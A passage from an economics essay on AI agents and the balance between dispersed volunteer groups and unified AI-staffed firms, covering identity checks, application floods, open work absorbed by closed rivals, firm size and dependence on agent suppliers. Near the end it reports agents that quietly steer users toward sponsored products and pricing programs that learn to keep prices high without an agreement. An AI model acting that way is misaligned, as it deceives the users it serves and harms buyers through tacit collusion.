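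Members also have to know who they are dealing with. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents do not yet have an equivalent of the registration systems that let people and companies hold one another to contracts. One organization could pose as hundreds of members, take their shares and do none of the work. Shahidi and colleagues discuss possible remedies, such as the World Foundation's system, which scans people's irises to confirm that each account belongs to a different human. Whoever runs such a system could presumably shut people out, which would give the dispersed group a central authority.

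AI agents can also create new shared problems. If 1,000 job seekers use AI to send 200 applications each instead of ten, employers receive 200,000 instead of 10,000 for the same number of jobs. Everyone might prefer fewer applications, but anyone who cuts back alone only hurts their own chances. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees and limits. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, already lets their owners charge AI agents for each visit.

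### What a closed rival can take

Openly shared work also helps a unified rival. Grokipedia began with much of Wikipedia's text. An AI-staffed company can run Linux and download open-weight models, but volunteers can't use what the company keeps private.

Suppose volunteers and a company each make 100 improvements to a program a year, but only the volunteers publish theirs. After five years the volunteers have 500 improvements and the company can have 1,000, its own 500 plus theirs. If the volunteers work twice as fast, they have 1,000 and the company can have 1,500. As long as the company can easily adopt the volunteers' work, the volunteers can't get ahead of it.

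This hardly matters to people who only want a good encyclopedia. It matters more when the two sides compete for users or donations, or when one defends a computer network against the other.

Licences only partly prevent companies from keeping their changes private. The Linux kernel's licence allows this if a company runs the altered kernel only on its own servers. AI staff could also reduce the expense of adapting private changes to each new release, so an AI-staffed company would have less reason to share them than companies do today.

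Human companies also lose knowledge when employees leave for a competitor or an open project. Confidentiality agreements slow this down but can't stop it. An AI-staffed organization has few employees who could leave, and it can keep its models' parameters secret. AI companies do publish some models, but usually ones months behind the best.

### Forces on the size of firms

Hadfield and Koh conclude that many of the usual reasons one big firm doesn't produce everything, such as slow communication and the need to supervise staff, apply to people but not to AI. They add that a company's AI agents produce training data as they work. The company can use this data to improve one agent, then copy the improvement to all the others. A larger company collects more data and has more agents to improve, so its costs may keep falling as it grows. Its agents may also be able to apply what they learn in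 one industry to another. In a 2023 model by Koh and two colleagues, firms can merge or split. As it becomes cheaper to keep different abilities in one firm, the model's economy changes suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that each operate in many industries.

Hadfield and Koh mostly argue that AI favours larger firms, and say less about forces in the other direction. Agents that compare offers make it easier to buy from outsiders, as Shahidi and colleagues argue, and AI staff may be hard to control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model also shows how AI could produce larger firms, as does the model by Imas and colleagues, though the latter isn't an independent opinion because Koh helped write it.

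Firms would also still have other functions if transaction costs fell. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, describe firms as powerful aggregators of information, essential to producing and organizing knowledge. A group that hires a new specialist for every task could lose what earlier specialists learned, even if finding each one costs little.

### Who supplies the agents

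Dispersed people would also depend on whoever provides their agents. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform's own agent may work better there but steer people toward what the platform wants to sell. The platform may also slow down or block agents that users bring.

An AI agent may not serve its user's interests, even when it appears to. According to MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, users can't see whether an agent found the best offer or has an incentive to promote sponsored products. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a supplier could sell competing shops agents that are good at keeping prices high. Experiments, and evidence from German petrol stations after pricing software arrived in 2017, suggest that separate programs can learn to keep prices high without an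 agreement between their owners.

Suppose ten million people use personal agents, but only three companies supply the underlying models. If one company changes its model, millions of agents may start behaving differently on the same day, and they may make the same mistakes. The group would then have the weaknesses of identical copies without their common aim. Automated trading programs probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes.

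The supplier might be the unified organization that the population is trying to compete with. An AI company could keep its best model for its own staff and sell everyone else an older one. If the most successful agent providers are those that train their own models, Shahidi and colleagues expect the market for agents to be about as concentrated as the market for models. Klein and Wieczorek warn that a shared protocol could become a gatekeeper controlled by one company.

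Open-weight models would reduce this dependence, but people would still have to pay for computing power, and the large platforms could refuse to deal with their agents.
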